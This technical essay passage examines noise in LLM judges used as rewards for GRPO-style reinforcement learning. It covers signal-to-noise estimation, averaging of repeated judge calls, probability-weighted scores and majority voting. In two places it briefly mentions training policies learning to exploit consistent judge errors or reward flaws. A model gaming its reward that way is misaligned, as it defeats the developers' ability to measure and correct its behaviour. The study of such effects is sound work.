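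A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can compute such a mean from one call. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the probability-weighted mean predicted human preferences better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored single answers without reasoning, the mean raised accuracy from 84% to 88% on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. Much of this gain came from ties. The most likely scores were equal in 17% of pairs, and the mean favored the right answer in 72% of those. The method works less well when the judge reasons before scoring, because the probabilities then reflect only the one line of reasoning it happened to write. Reasoning before scoring cut the spread of GPT-4o's score distribution by more than half.

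Averaging repeated calls raised the correlation with human scores by 0.03 to 0.05 for Yamauchi and colleagues, but most of the disagreement with people remained. This qualifies Sunkavalli's advice that averaging makes a score stable but not more accurate.

### Two local judges and nine human raters

A second test, in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), uses much smaller judges. It covers 300 answers that GPT-2, a weak early language model with 124 million parameters, gave to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two judges running on local hardware scored each answer three times.

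| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation across repeats | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Mean absolute error | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average over-scoring | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Its noise was about a hundredth of its typical error, so averaging more calls would not have visibly reduced that error. Much of the error came from over-scoring, but the judges also ranked the answers poorly, as the low correlations show. LLaMA's correlation was 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics.

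Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, so their high consistency may come from that setting rather than the models. The human raters also agree unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967, far above the agreement between ASAP's trained raters. The correlations mix answers to different questions, but a GRPO group contains only answers to the same question.

The two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with people. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) found a similar pattern in eight grading setups. Four setups with a small model agreed with one another at 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement, but agreed with human raters at less than 0.20. Setups with a larger model agreed with humans at 0.41 to 0.57, about as well as the two humans agreed with each other.

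Changing the instructions can alter a judge's accuracy with little effect on its consistency. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the scoring criteria and the reference answer from GPT-4o's prompt, its self-agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) fell only from 0.908 to 0.896, while its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.666 to 0.487. A developer who monitored only consistency would have missed the drop in accuracy, and a policy can learn to exploit consistent errors.

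### Why the essay audit finds so little noise

Part of the contrast with pairwise studies comes from the choice of statistic. If scores follow a bell curve, the ENEM noise is large enough to reverse the order of about one in ten randomly chosen pairs of essays on the same topic, even though a reliability of 0.88 sounds better than a flip rate of 13.6%.

The format of the judgment explains less of the difference in noise between the two studies than it might seem to. When Yagubyan's judges scored answers separately on a numeric scale, noise still made up 44.7% of the variance in those scores, compared with 12% of the combined variance of essays and noise in the ENEM essay audit. As a percentage of each scale, the standard deviation of the noise was about 7% in Yagubyan's experiment and 4% on ENEM, while that of quality was about 7% in Yagubyan's experiment and 12% on ENEM. The lower noise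 and the wider range of quality contribute about equally to ENEM's smaller share of noise.

The lower noise has several possible causes. An ENEM total adds up five scores, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The temperature was 0.7 rather than 1, and the judges wrote almost nothing before the score, which left little text that could vary from call to call.

The range is wider because Sunkavalli drew essays by many students from across the range of human scores, while Yagubyan chose only good answers. Sunkavalli acknowledges that every ratio involving the essay variance depends on how the essays were chosen. Rollouts in a GRPO group are likely to be more alike than essays by different students, so the table shows φ calculated for groups that vary less in quality, with the noise kept at the ENEM average of 43 points.

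| Standard deviation of quality | φ with 1 call | φ with 3 calls | Calls needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 points (ENEM essays) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 59 points | 0.65 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 29 points | 0.31 | 0.58 | 9 |

Halving the spread of quality quadruples the number of calls the formula requires, before rounding up. A judge that needs one call per essay in the audit would need nine if the answers differed a quarter as much in quality.

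## The Thomson training run: measuring judge noise against real differences

The number of judge calls a reward needs depends on how much one policy's answers to the same prompt differ, and essays by different students give little idea of that spread. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure it before training starts. The August 2026 report covers two language models that the information company Thomson Reuters built from open-weight Qwen models for legal, tax and journalism work. The team estimates that the final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000 in computing.

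Reinforcement learning was the last stage of that run. Code computes some of the rewards, such as whether a cited case exists, but judges supply at least 16 of about 25. The algorithm, group sequence policy optimization, differs from GRPO in applying the clipping rule to whole answers instead of single tokens. It computes advantages with the same formula, including the division by the group's standard deviation. Each answer is graded only once during training, so all the noise of a single judge call enters the update.

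### Reliability as a cheap first test

Chen and colleagues want a judge to have what they call calibration, meaning its scores differ where legal and other experts see a difference in quality. They also want what they call discriminative reliability, meaning its scores separate answers to the same prompt by more than its own noise. Experts can't review a judge again after every change to its prompt, rubric, model or settings. Testing reliability takes only repeated judge calls, so the team does that first and then uses expert comparisons to check calibration.

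The test has to compare answers to the same prompt, because scores can vary a lot between prompts without that variation helping training. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 74% of the variance in a judge's scores lay between prompts, as did 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Both sets of scores tended to be low on the same prompts, which raised their overall correlation. Within a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

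### Estimating the SNR

The team takes P prompts with N answers each and sends every answer to the same judge J times, with the same instructions and settings. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Compute the variance of each answer's J scores, dividing by J − 1, and average it over all the answers. This is the variance of the judge noise.
2. Pick one of the J scores at random for each answer, as if the judge had graded it once, and compute the variance across the group, dividing by N − 1. Average this over all possible picks and all prompts. This is the variance of the advantages in training, before the division by the standard deviation.
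3. Subtract the first variance from the second. A single score is the expected score plus noise, so the variance across a group is the variance of the expected scores plus the variance of the noise. The subtraction leaves the variance of the expected scores.

The signal-to-noise ratio follows from the two measured variances:

SNR² = (variance of single-call scores / variance of judge noise) − 1

Step 2 can be done without drawing the random picks, because their average variance equals the variance of the answers' J-call averages plus (J − 1)/J times the noise variance.

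The four answers from the earlier example, with true qualities of 5, 6, 7 and 8, show the arithmetic. The first call below has the noisy scores from that example, and the second has other scores the same unbiased judge could give.

| True quality | First call | Second call | Average | Variance of the two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 0.98 |
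| 8 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 0.72 |

The last column averages 0.925, which is the estimated noise variance. The four averages have a variance of 1.00. Adding half of 0.925 gives a single-call variance of about 1.46. Subtracting 0.925 from that leaves 0.54 as the variance of the real differences. The estimated SNR is the square root of 0.54/0.925, or 0.76.

The correct SNR is 1.29, the square root of 1.67, because the true qualities have a variance of 5/3, or 1.67, and the noise has a variance of 1. The earlier variance of 1.25 used a divisor of four instead of three. Eight calls on one group are far too few to estimate the SNR closely. With 50 prompts, four answers each and four calls per answer, or 800 calls, its standard error would be about 0.1 if both the qualities and the noise followed a bell curve. Chen and colleagues describe the method without saying how many prompts, answers or calls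 they used.

### Why the averages need a correction

If we average the J scores for each answer, the variance of those averages still includes 1/J of the noise variance, as in Sunkavalli's audit. Step 3 subtracts this share, which corrects the signal estimate for any J. Without the subtraction, a judge whose scores had nothing to do with the answers would get an SNR of 0.5 with four calls per answer and 0.71 with two, though the true value is 0. Making fewer calls would therefore make a worthless judge look better.

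The opposite mistake is to assume that the averages resemble the scores used in training. In the running example, averages of four calls would have a variance of 1.92, of which 0.25 is noise. Single calls have a variance of 2.67, of which 1 is noise. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the training scores are much less noisy than they are.

The correction assumes that the J calls are independent. With cached scores or a fixed seed, the measured noise is zero and the SNR appears infinite, because the calculation counts chance errors as real differences between answers. A developer who plans to fix the seed in training should therefore vary it during the test.

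### How closely noisy advantages follow noise-free ones

The SNR also gives the correlation between the advantages that training uses and those it would get from the judge's expected scores. A noisy advantage is the noise-free one plus some independent noise, so the covariance of the two is just the variance of the expected scores, σ²(answers). Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

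correlation = σ²(answers) / (σ(answers) × √(σ²(answers) + σ²(noise))) = SNR / √(1 + SNR²)

For the running example, this is 1.29 / √2.67, or 0.79. The formula describes many groups taken together, before the division by each group's standard deviation, and individual groups vary around it. The noisy set in the first-call column, for example, has a correlation of 0.74 with the true qualities.

The squared correlation, here 62.5%, is the share of the variance in the advantages that comes from the expected scores. It is also the essay audit's reliability coefficient φ for a single call, calculated with the spread among answers to one prompt instead of essays on one topic.

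*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a similar ratio to calculate the probability that GRPO gives an answer an advantage with the correct sign when the answer's quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean. The table gives this probability for a large group with normally distributed noise. The SNR for Yagubyan's pairs is a rough estimate from the average gap between GPT-4.1-mini's scores for the two answers in each pair.

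| Case | SNR | Correlation | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan's closely matched pairs | about 0.4 | about 0.4 | about 66% |
| ENEM essays, a quarter of the spread in quality | 0.67 | 0.56 | 75% |
| Running example | 1.29 | 0.79 | 90% |
| ENEM essays, half the spread | 1.4 | 0.81 | 91% |
| ENEM essays | 2.7 | 0.94 | over 99% |

An SNR near 1, where noise and real differences are equally large, gives a correlation of 0.71. Training averages over many groups, so a reward this noisy can still be usable. Averaging k independent calls per answer multiplies the SNR by the square root of k.

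If the policy's answers become more alike during training, the SNR falls even though the judge stays the same. Halving their spread in the running example would lower the SNR to 0.65 and the correlation to 0.54. The team measures the SNR on a fixed set of answers, so to detect the drop it would have to measure again on answers from a later checkpoint.

### What happens when the answers are equally good

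When all the answers to a prompt are equally good, the group's SNR is 0, and dividing by the standard deviation turns noise into full-size advantages. The earlier scores of 7.6, 6.5, 7.1 and 6.8 become advantages of +1.48, −1.23, +0.25 and −0.49.

More judge calls don't solve this. Suppose the judge grades each answer 100 times, and the averages are 7.06, 6.95, 7.01 and 6.98. The noise is ten times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are exactly the same. Averaging does help in groups where the expected scores differ, because the noise shrinks and the real differences remain.

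The exception is an exact tie, which gives every answer an advantage of zero. Ties are common when a judge uses a coarse scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a judge with about 20 score levels gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores, so many of the judge's ties were between answers with different reference scores.

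Averaging several calls per answer breaks such ties. Suppose a judge gives each of four equally good answers a 7 with probability 90% and an 8 with probability 10%. With one call per answer, all four scores are equal 66% of the time, and the group then has no effect on the policy. With the mean of eight calls, they are equal only about 6% of the time, so more of these groups would push the policy in a random direction at full strength. A majority vote over the eight calls would almost always return a 7 and so keep the ties.

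Some of Thomson's own rewards rarely produce ties. For legal reasoning, document drafting and transactional work, the judge scores four to six criteria from 1 to 7, and the reward is their geometric mean, rescaled from 0 to 1. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge gives each a 6 on all five criteria, except for one stray 5. The answer with the 5 has a mean of 5.79 instead of 6. After the division, its advantage is −2.65, twice the size of any noise-free advantage in the running example.

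*Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a 2026 study of models that recommend lists of items, shows how far this can go.

In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the reward is the share of responders who named a recommended item. Advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if only one list in a group scores, matching an item that one of 40 responders named earns the same advantage as matching an item that all 40 named. The divisor differs 40-fold between these two cases, whereas with 0/1 rewards and groups of eight it can vary only by a factor of 1.51. One run with the averaged reward broke down after about 850 steps, but another that also controlled list length trained normally, so the paper treats the 40-fold difference as a worst case.

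### Evidence on removing the division

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the division on open-ended prompts. Removing the division raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on creative writing from 61.1% to 68.1%. On mathematics, where the rewards were exact, the division made little difference.

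These results fit the argument about noise but don't isolate the effect of noise. The reward came from a learned reward model, which normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors were not judge noise. Removing the division also changes how much each prompt counts in the update. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a similar problem in image generation, where reward models give similar images nearly identical scores and the division magnifies the differences.

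Chen and colleagues have a reason to keep the division, since they train on many kinds of task at once and tasks whose rewards vary more would otherwise dominate the update. Dividing by the typical spread for a whole task, rather than for each group, would also put the tasks on a common scale, and the advantages in a group of near-identical scores would stay small. The evidence for such a change is mixed. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* tried a divisor computed over the whole batch, and the averaged reward kept improving, but the usual division within each group worked better for a 2-billion-parameter model.

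The Thomson team does correct for a related problem, which is that judge calls sometimes fail. The training code replaces each missing reward with the average of the group's successful ones, which can inflate the advantages of the graded answers. Suppose two of eight answers get scores of 6 and 8 and the other six calls fail. The code fills in six 7s, so the standard deviation is only 0.5 and the two graded answers get advantages of −2 and +2. If the judge had returned four 6s and four 8s, the advantages would have been −1 and +1. The code therefore shrinks the advantages of groups with many filled-in rewards. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) applies the same idea to unreliable scores. It assesses every rollout twice, uses the pairs to estimate how reliable the group's scores are, and shrinks the advantages when reliability is low. Its experiments concern policies that exploit flaws in the reward, rather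 than ordinary judge noise.

The division also limits what a developer can learn from an average SNR. Suppose half the prompts for a reward produce equally good answers, and the other half produce answers whose expected scores have a variance of 3.33. With a noise variance of 1, the overall SNR is 1.29, the same as in the running example. The prompts with equally good answers contribute only noise, and the division raises their share of the total variance in the advantages from 19% to half. A developer could distinguish this case from the running example by looking at how the spread of scores varies between prompts.

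### How the team used the screen

The team measured the SNR whenever it changed the judge model, the grading prompt, the amount of reasoning before a score, or the number of criteria in one call. It rejected versions in which noise accounted for most of the apparent differences between answers. It did not try to make the SNR as high as possible. Together with the expert comparisons, these tests led to several rules for spending judge computation:

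- **Judge size:** Small judges handle simple tasks. The team moves to a stronger judge when a better prompt or rubric doesn't make the scores reliable enough.
- **Reasoning effort:** Only the hardest judgments get the judge's full reasoning mode.
- **Criteria per call:** One call can check several related points, such as several claims against the same document. The team tests different batch sizes, because too many points in one call make the grading ambiguous.

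The team also prefers separate criteria to a single overall score. For an overall score, the judge has to weigh several qualities against one another, and Chen and colleagues argue that the weighting changes from call to call. Errors in many small judgments can also partly cancel, as in the ENEM totals. The factuality reward averages a value between 0 and 1 for each claim, so one wrong verdict in a 40-claim answer moves the reward by at most 0.025.

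The team combined the criterion scores with a geometric mean so that a serious weakness would pull the whole score down. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3. The geometric mean also makes the reward more sensitive to noise in the weakest criterion. If the judge gives a 2 instead of a 1, the ordinary mean rises by 0.25 and the geometric mean by 0.81.

Pass-or-fail checks can add even more noise. A response that isn't the type of document the user asked for gets a reward of 0, however good it is otherwise. If the judge wrongly failed a response worth 0.8 in one call out of 20, that alone would give its reward a standard deviation of 0.17. An SNR measured on the final reward, after all the criteria and checks, would include these effects.

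### Did the SNR predict which rewards improved?

Chen and colleagues say that the SNR, though imperfect, predicted whether a reward would improve during training. This is plausible because a reward with an SNR near 0 gives the policy almost nothing consistent to learn from. But they publish no SNR values for individual rewards, no cutoff for rejection and no count of rejected versions, so readers can't check the claim.

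The published reward curves cover the first stage of reinforcement learning. The smaller model's score for general legal questions rose from about 0.87 to 0.94, and its score for the clarity of its research reports from 0.91 to 0.95. Completeness, which measures how much of the expected content a report covers, stayed fairly flat and noisy. Drafting scores rose and then lost some of their gain, while transactional scores leveled off early.

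A noisy judge could make the completeness curve flat and jagged, but so could other causes. Each point averages over many rollouts, which cancels much of the judge noise, so the jaggedness may instead come from the prompts changing from step to step. The curve may be flat because covering everything an expert expects is harder to learn than writing clearly. Telling these causes apart requires the SNR of each reward.

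The curves also leave out the most informative cases, the rewards that failed the screen and so never reached the main training run. A proper test would measure the SNR of many candidate rewards, train on all of them, including those with low SNR, and compare SNR with improvement. The finished models beat their starting points on many benchmarks, so training with one judge call per answer can be part of a successful process. But the models also went through other kinds of training, and the team reports no comparison run without the screen.

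### A high SNR does not make a judge right

The judge being tested also produces the reward curve, so even perfectly predicting which rewards improve would not show that the answers improve. Chen and colleagues warn that the screen does not establish calibration and does not replace expert review or further checks in training.

In the running example, suppose a judge has the same noise as before but adds 5 points to the weakest answer, so the expected scores for the four answers are 10, 6, 7 and 8. Their variance is 2.92, and the SNR rises from 1.29 to 1.71. The judge is better by this measure, but it now ranks the worst answer first, and its expected scores have a correlation of −0.38 with true quality. Similarly, a judge that scored answers only by word count would have no noise, regardless of how good the answers were.

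Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between a single noisy score and true quality equals the correlation between the expected score and quality, multiplied by SNR / √(1 + SNR²). If the expected scores correlate with quality at 0.9 and the SNR is 1.29, a single score correlates with quality at 0.71, and removing all the noise would raise that to 0.9. If the expected scores correlate at only 0.5, a single score at the same SNR correlates at 0.40, and averaging repeated calls cannot raise that above 0.5.

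## Averaging eight scores per answer: a test on RewardBench 2

A benchmark with known correct answers can show how much judge noise lowers accuracy and how much of that loss averaging recovers. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tests five judges from OpenAI and Anthropic on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2. The examples cover factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, precise formatting instructions and refusal of harmful requests. Each has a query and four answers, one of them correct.

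The judge sees one answer at a time, writes a short explanation, then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 10. It gets the example right only if the correct answer scores higher than all the others, so a tie for first place counts as an error. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The main runs used a temperature of 1, with extended reasoning turned off. With one call per answer, GPT-5.4 got 71.7% of the examples right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 72.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

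### Why averaging k calls divides the noise variance by k

Each score is the answer's expected score μ plus noise e with variance σ². The mean of k scores is

mean = μ + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k) / k

The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the noise terms has variance kσ². Dividing a quantity by k divides its variance by k², which gives

variance of the mean = kσ² / k² = σ² / k

The standard deviation therefore falls in proportion to 1/√k. Averaging four calls halves it, and averaging sixteen halves it again. This holds for any noise distribution as long as the calls are independent. Averaging does not remove bias, which is part of μ.

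The same rule gives the chance of putting two answers in the wrong order. If each answer's score is a mean of k calls, the noise in the difference between them has variance 2σ²/k. For normally distributed noise and expected scores that differ by d, the worse answer comes out ahead with probability

P(wrong order) = Φ(−d√k / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the running example, σ is 1 and neighboring answers are one point apart. One call each gives Φ(−0.71), or 24%, and four calls each give Φ(−1.41), or 8%.

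| Difference in expected score | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36% | 31% | 24% | 16% |
| 1 point | 24% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 points | 8% | 2% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Reaching the same error rate takes four times as many judge calls when two answers are half a point apart as when they are a point apart. Across the running example, the correlation between noisy and noise-free advantages rises from 0.79 with one call per answer to 0.88 with two, 0.93 with four and 0.96 with eight.

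### Accuracy with one to eight calls

Averaging eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points, and its smaller versions gained more.

| Judge | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 68.1% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

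These gains roughly follow the 1/k rule. Averaging two calls removes half the noise variance and averaging eight removes seven eighths, so the second call accounts for 57% of the reduction from all eight. It also produced 57% of the accuracy gain for GPT-5.4 and the mini model, though accuracy need not rise in proportion to the variance removed. Three calls produced about 70% of the gain for all three models. The eighth call added only 0.1 points for GPT-5.4.

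Eight samples cost 5.0 times as much as one, because Lail and Markham requested them together and the provider charged for the input text only once. Eight separate requests would have cost eight times as much as one. If the cost rises evenly, each extra sample costs about 0.57 times as much as a single call, and three samples cost about 2.1 times as much. The last five samples would then cost more than the first three, and they add another 3.1 points.

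Averaging costs less with a smaller judge. Eight samples from the mini model cost 1.2 times as much as one from GPT-5.4 and were 7.5 points more accurate. Eight from the nano model nearly matched the accuracy of a single GPT-5.4 call at 0.4 times the cost. Even after averaging, however, the small judges didn't always agree with GPT-5.4. The mini model picked the same winner as GPT-5.4's eight-call average 65.1% of the time with one call, 77.5% with five and 78.7% with eight. Lail and Markham can't tell whether the remaining difference is noise or lasting disagreement, but the small gain from five calls to eight suggests that much of it is disagreement.

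### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

Averaging changed how GPT-5.4 failed as well as how often. The last row of this table is 100% minus the reported accuracy and tie rate, assuming the tie rate counts ties for first place.

| Outcome | One call | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Wrong answer wins | 7.9% | 14.0% |

The share of ties fell by 15.9 points, while the share of correct winners rose by 9.8 points and that of wrong winners by 6.1. If every tie were between two answers, one of them correct, breaking ties at random would have picked the correct answer half the time. This would have raised the one-call accuracy to 81.9% and the eight-call accuracy to 83.8%, a difference of only about 2 points. The true difference is larger if many ties were among three answers or left out the correct one.

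The 9.8-point gain probably overstates how much averaging would help GRPO training, because GRPO doesn't count a tie as a mistake. Tied answers get the same advantage, so a tie loses some signal but doesn't push the policy toward the worse answer.

Ties also help explain a surprising result about temperature. The standard deviation of an answer's repeated scores averaged only about 0.3 points, so many calls returned the same whole number. When two answers both usually get an 8, averaging can separate them only because one gets a 7 more often than the other.

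Lowering the temperature removes much of this useful variation. GPT-5.4's accuracy with one call was between 71% and 73% at all four temperatures tested, from 0 to 1. Averaging eight calls raised it to 77.1% at temperature 0 and 81.5% at temperature 1, so a developer who plans to average should not lower the temperature. Lail and Markham attribute the 4.6-point gain at temperature 0 to rounding differences on the provider's processors.

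### Better instructions, reference scores and a second judge

Lail and Markham tested three other techniques, alone and with averaging. The costs are relative to one GPT-5.4 call per answer.

| Judge and method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one call | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one call with a criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight calls | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight calls with a criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
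| GPT-5.4, eight calls with a scored example | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Criterion, scored example, and eight calls to both GPT-5.4 and mini | 82.6% | 6.8 |
| Blend of GPT-5.4 and mini scores | 80.2% | 6.1 |
| More GPT-5.4 calls for uncertain answers | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight calls with a criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight calls | 82.7% | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight calls with a criterion | 83.4% | 5.4 |
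| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight calls | 84.8% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight calls with a criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 13.5 points is the difference in accuracy between the last row and a single call to Sonnet 4.6, a different model. Lail and Markham give no single-call result for Haiku, so it is unknown how much of its accuracy comes from averaging.

A criterion is one sentence that directs the judge to what matters for the type of question. For mathematics, this is valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. Lail and Markham fixed the sentences before collecting any data. With one call, the criterion raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics from 61.2% to 73.2%. It left the noise almost unchanged, so it helps by separating good answers from bad ones more clearly. That explains why it still added 2.1 points of accuracy when eight calls were averaged.

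The benefit depends on the judge. With eight calls, Sonnet 4.6 gained only 0.7 points overall from the criterion, which is within the margin of error, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 89.0% to 75.3%. That is a large drop for chance alone to explain, even with only 183 mathematics examples. A developer would need to test a new criterion on the judge that will use it.

Lail and Markham also tried showing the judge another question with a scored answer, as a reference point for the scale. With one call, this raised accuracy to between 72.4% and 73.8%, depending on the example. A poor answer worked slightly better than a good one, and examples from another category worked about as well as examples from the same one. With eight calls, the benefit disappeared. They suggest that averaging had already removed the variation that the reference point would have reduced.

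**Escalation** means using the cheap mini model to judge easy answers and paying for GPT-5.4 only when the mini model's eight scores vary widely. But the variation was a poor guide to mistakes. Given one example that the judge got right and one that it got wrong, the wrong one had the larger variation only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Replacing the scores of some answers also rarely changed which of the four answers came first.

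Blending the two judges' scores reached 83.2% on the data used to tune the blend, but only 80.2% on about 340 held-out examples. Adjusting the number of GPT-5.4 calls to the mini model's uncertainty gave 74.9%, while eight mini calls scored higher and cost less. The margins of error for the 80.2% and 74.9% results are more than 4 points, but neither result suggests an advantage over simple averaging.

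Escalation can also bias the rewards in GRPO. If GPT-5.4 scores half a point lower than the mini model on average, escalated answers lose an average of half a point relative to the non-escalated answers in their group. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't correct this, because the offset affects only some of the answers.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) avoids this by using one judge throughout and giving more calls to answers with noisier scores. It aims to minimize the largest error in any answer's average score. The variance of a mean of k scores is σ²/k, so equal precision requires calls in proportion to the noise variance, and an answer with twice the standard deviation gets four times the calls. For picking a winner, this can waste calls on an answer whose scores vary between 2 and 4 and that has no chance of winning. The aim suits GRPO better because GRPO uses every score in the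 group.

### Getting the average from one call

A judge that writes only a number doesn't need repeated calls, because its expected score can be computed from one call as the mean of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) instead estimates these probabilities from about 100 sampled outputs, which makes the weighted mean an ordinary mean of the sampled scores.

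The earlier example judge, which gives a 7 with probability 60%, an 8 with 30% and a 6 with 10%, has a noise variance of 0.36. Averaging 100 calls reduces this to 0.0036. Reading the probabilities gives the mean score of 7.2 from a single call, with no sampling noise.

The same method works for a yes-or-no verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". A sampled verdict records only "yes" or "no", so answers with a 55% and a 95% chance of "yes" will often get the same label. The method requires a service that returns token probabilities. According to the paper, one commercial service returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a 10-point scale but may omit some scores on a 100-point scale.

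*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines the weighted average with a 100-point scale. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the separate scores for two answers conflicted with the judge's direct comparison of them in 23.3% of pairs using ordinary 5-point scores and 14.9% using the paper's method. Equal scores count as a conflict whenever the comparison picks a winner, so some of the improvement comes from having fewer ties.

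The finer scale helped less consistently than the probability weighting. In a separate test of the components, the weighted average alone cut Llama 3.1 70B's conflicts from 23.3% to 17.1%, but adding the 100-point scale raised them to 17.9%. For GPT-4o, both changes helped. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise found that probability-weighted scores usually beat single scores, but that the best score range varied between judges and datasets.

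*TrustJudge* includes a small training test that uses scores to choose preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on such pairs. A Llama 3.1 8B policy won 24.2% of comparisons against a reference model when its training pairs came from the new scores, and 20.9% when they came from 5-point scores. The difference is 3.2 points, or 1.4 after adjusting for answer length. The paper's text gives it as 16.2 points, which is actually the gain over the model before preference training.

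### Why written reasoning limits this shortcut

The shortcut works less well when a judge explains its score first, and the law of total variance shows by how much. If R is the sampled reasoning and S is the score, then

Var(S) = E[Var(S | R)] + Var(E[S | R])

The term E[Var(S | R)] is the variance of the score once the reasoning is fixed, averaged over possible reasonings. Var(E[S | R]) is the variance of the expected score across reasonings. Taking the probability-weighted mean replaces S with E[S | R], which removes the first term and leaves the second.

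Suppose that half of a judge's explanations for an answer mention a missing step and half don't. After mentioning it, the judge gives a 6 with probability 90% and a 7 with probability 10%, for a mean of 6.1. Otherwise it gives an 8 with probability 90% and a 7 with probability 10%, for a mean of 7.9. The variance within each case is 0.09 and the variance between the two means is 0.81, so the total variance of the score is 0.90.

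| Method | Noise variance |
|---|---|
| One sampled score | 0.90 |
| One explanation, probability-weighted score | 0.81 |
| Mean of two full calls | 0.45 |
| Mean of eight full calls | 0.11 |
| Eight explanations, each with a probability-weighted score | 0.10 |

The shortcut removes only a tenth of the noise here, while a second full call removes half. If the reasoning completely determined the score, the shortcut would remove none of it.

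Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared probability-weighted scores with the most likely score. When Llama 3.1 8B judged without reasoning first, the weighted mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench by 7.1 points, from 72.2% to 79.3%. When it reasoned first, the gain was 3.1 points, from 69.6% to 72.7%. GPT-4o's gain fell from 4.0 points to 2.3 with reasoning. Each judge wrote only its most likely explanation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much scores vary between explanations.

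Lail and Markham's judges also explained their scores, so reading the token probabilities would probably not have matched eight full calls. Dropping the explanation makes that shortcut more effective but can make the judge worse. Wang and colleagues found that smaller judges often needed reasoning to compare two answers directly, even though they scored single answers better without it.

### When a majority vote makes a judge worse

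Averaging moves the result closer to a judge's usual judgment, which is wrong on some questions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) found this in *VL-RewardBench*, where judges compared two answers to a question about an image. They asked each judge several times, shuffling the order of the answers, and took the majority vote. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. Between one and five votes, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for Qwen2-VL-72B and 2.6 points for Molmo-72B. These models are old, but voting could lower a newer model's accuracy in the same way.

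If a judge picks the better answer in 40% of calls, a majority vote picks it 35% of the time with three calls, 25% with 11, and 7% with 51. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves more generally that, as the number of samples grows, the chance that the correct answer gets more votes than a given wrong answer goes to 1 if each sample is more likely to give the correct answer, and to 0 if each sample is more likely to give the wrong one. With only two options, the threshold is a 50% chance of picking the correct answer.

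*VL-RewardBench* contains many questions on the wrong side of that line. For about three quarters of its 1,250 pairs, Li and colleagues kept only comparisons that each of four small models got wrong in at least two of three votes, and then checked the labels by hand. Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B scored 43% and 44% on the benchmark. Judges did much better on randomly chosen pairs, with Gemini models scoring above 95%. Voting should therefore do less harm on ordinary questions than it did here.

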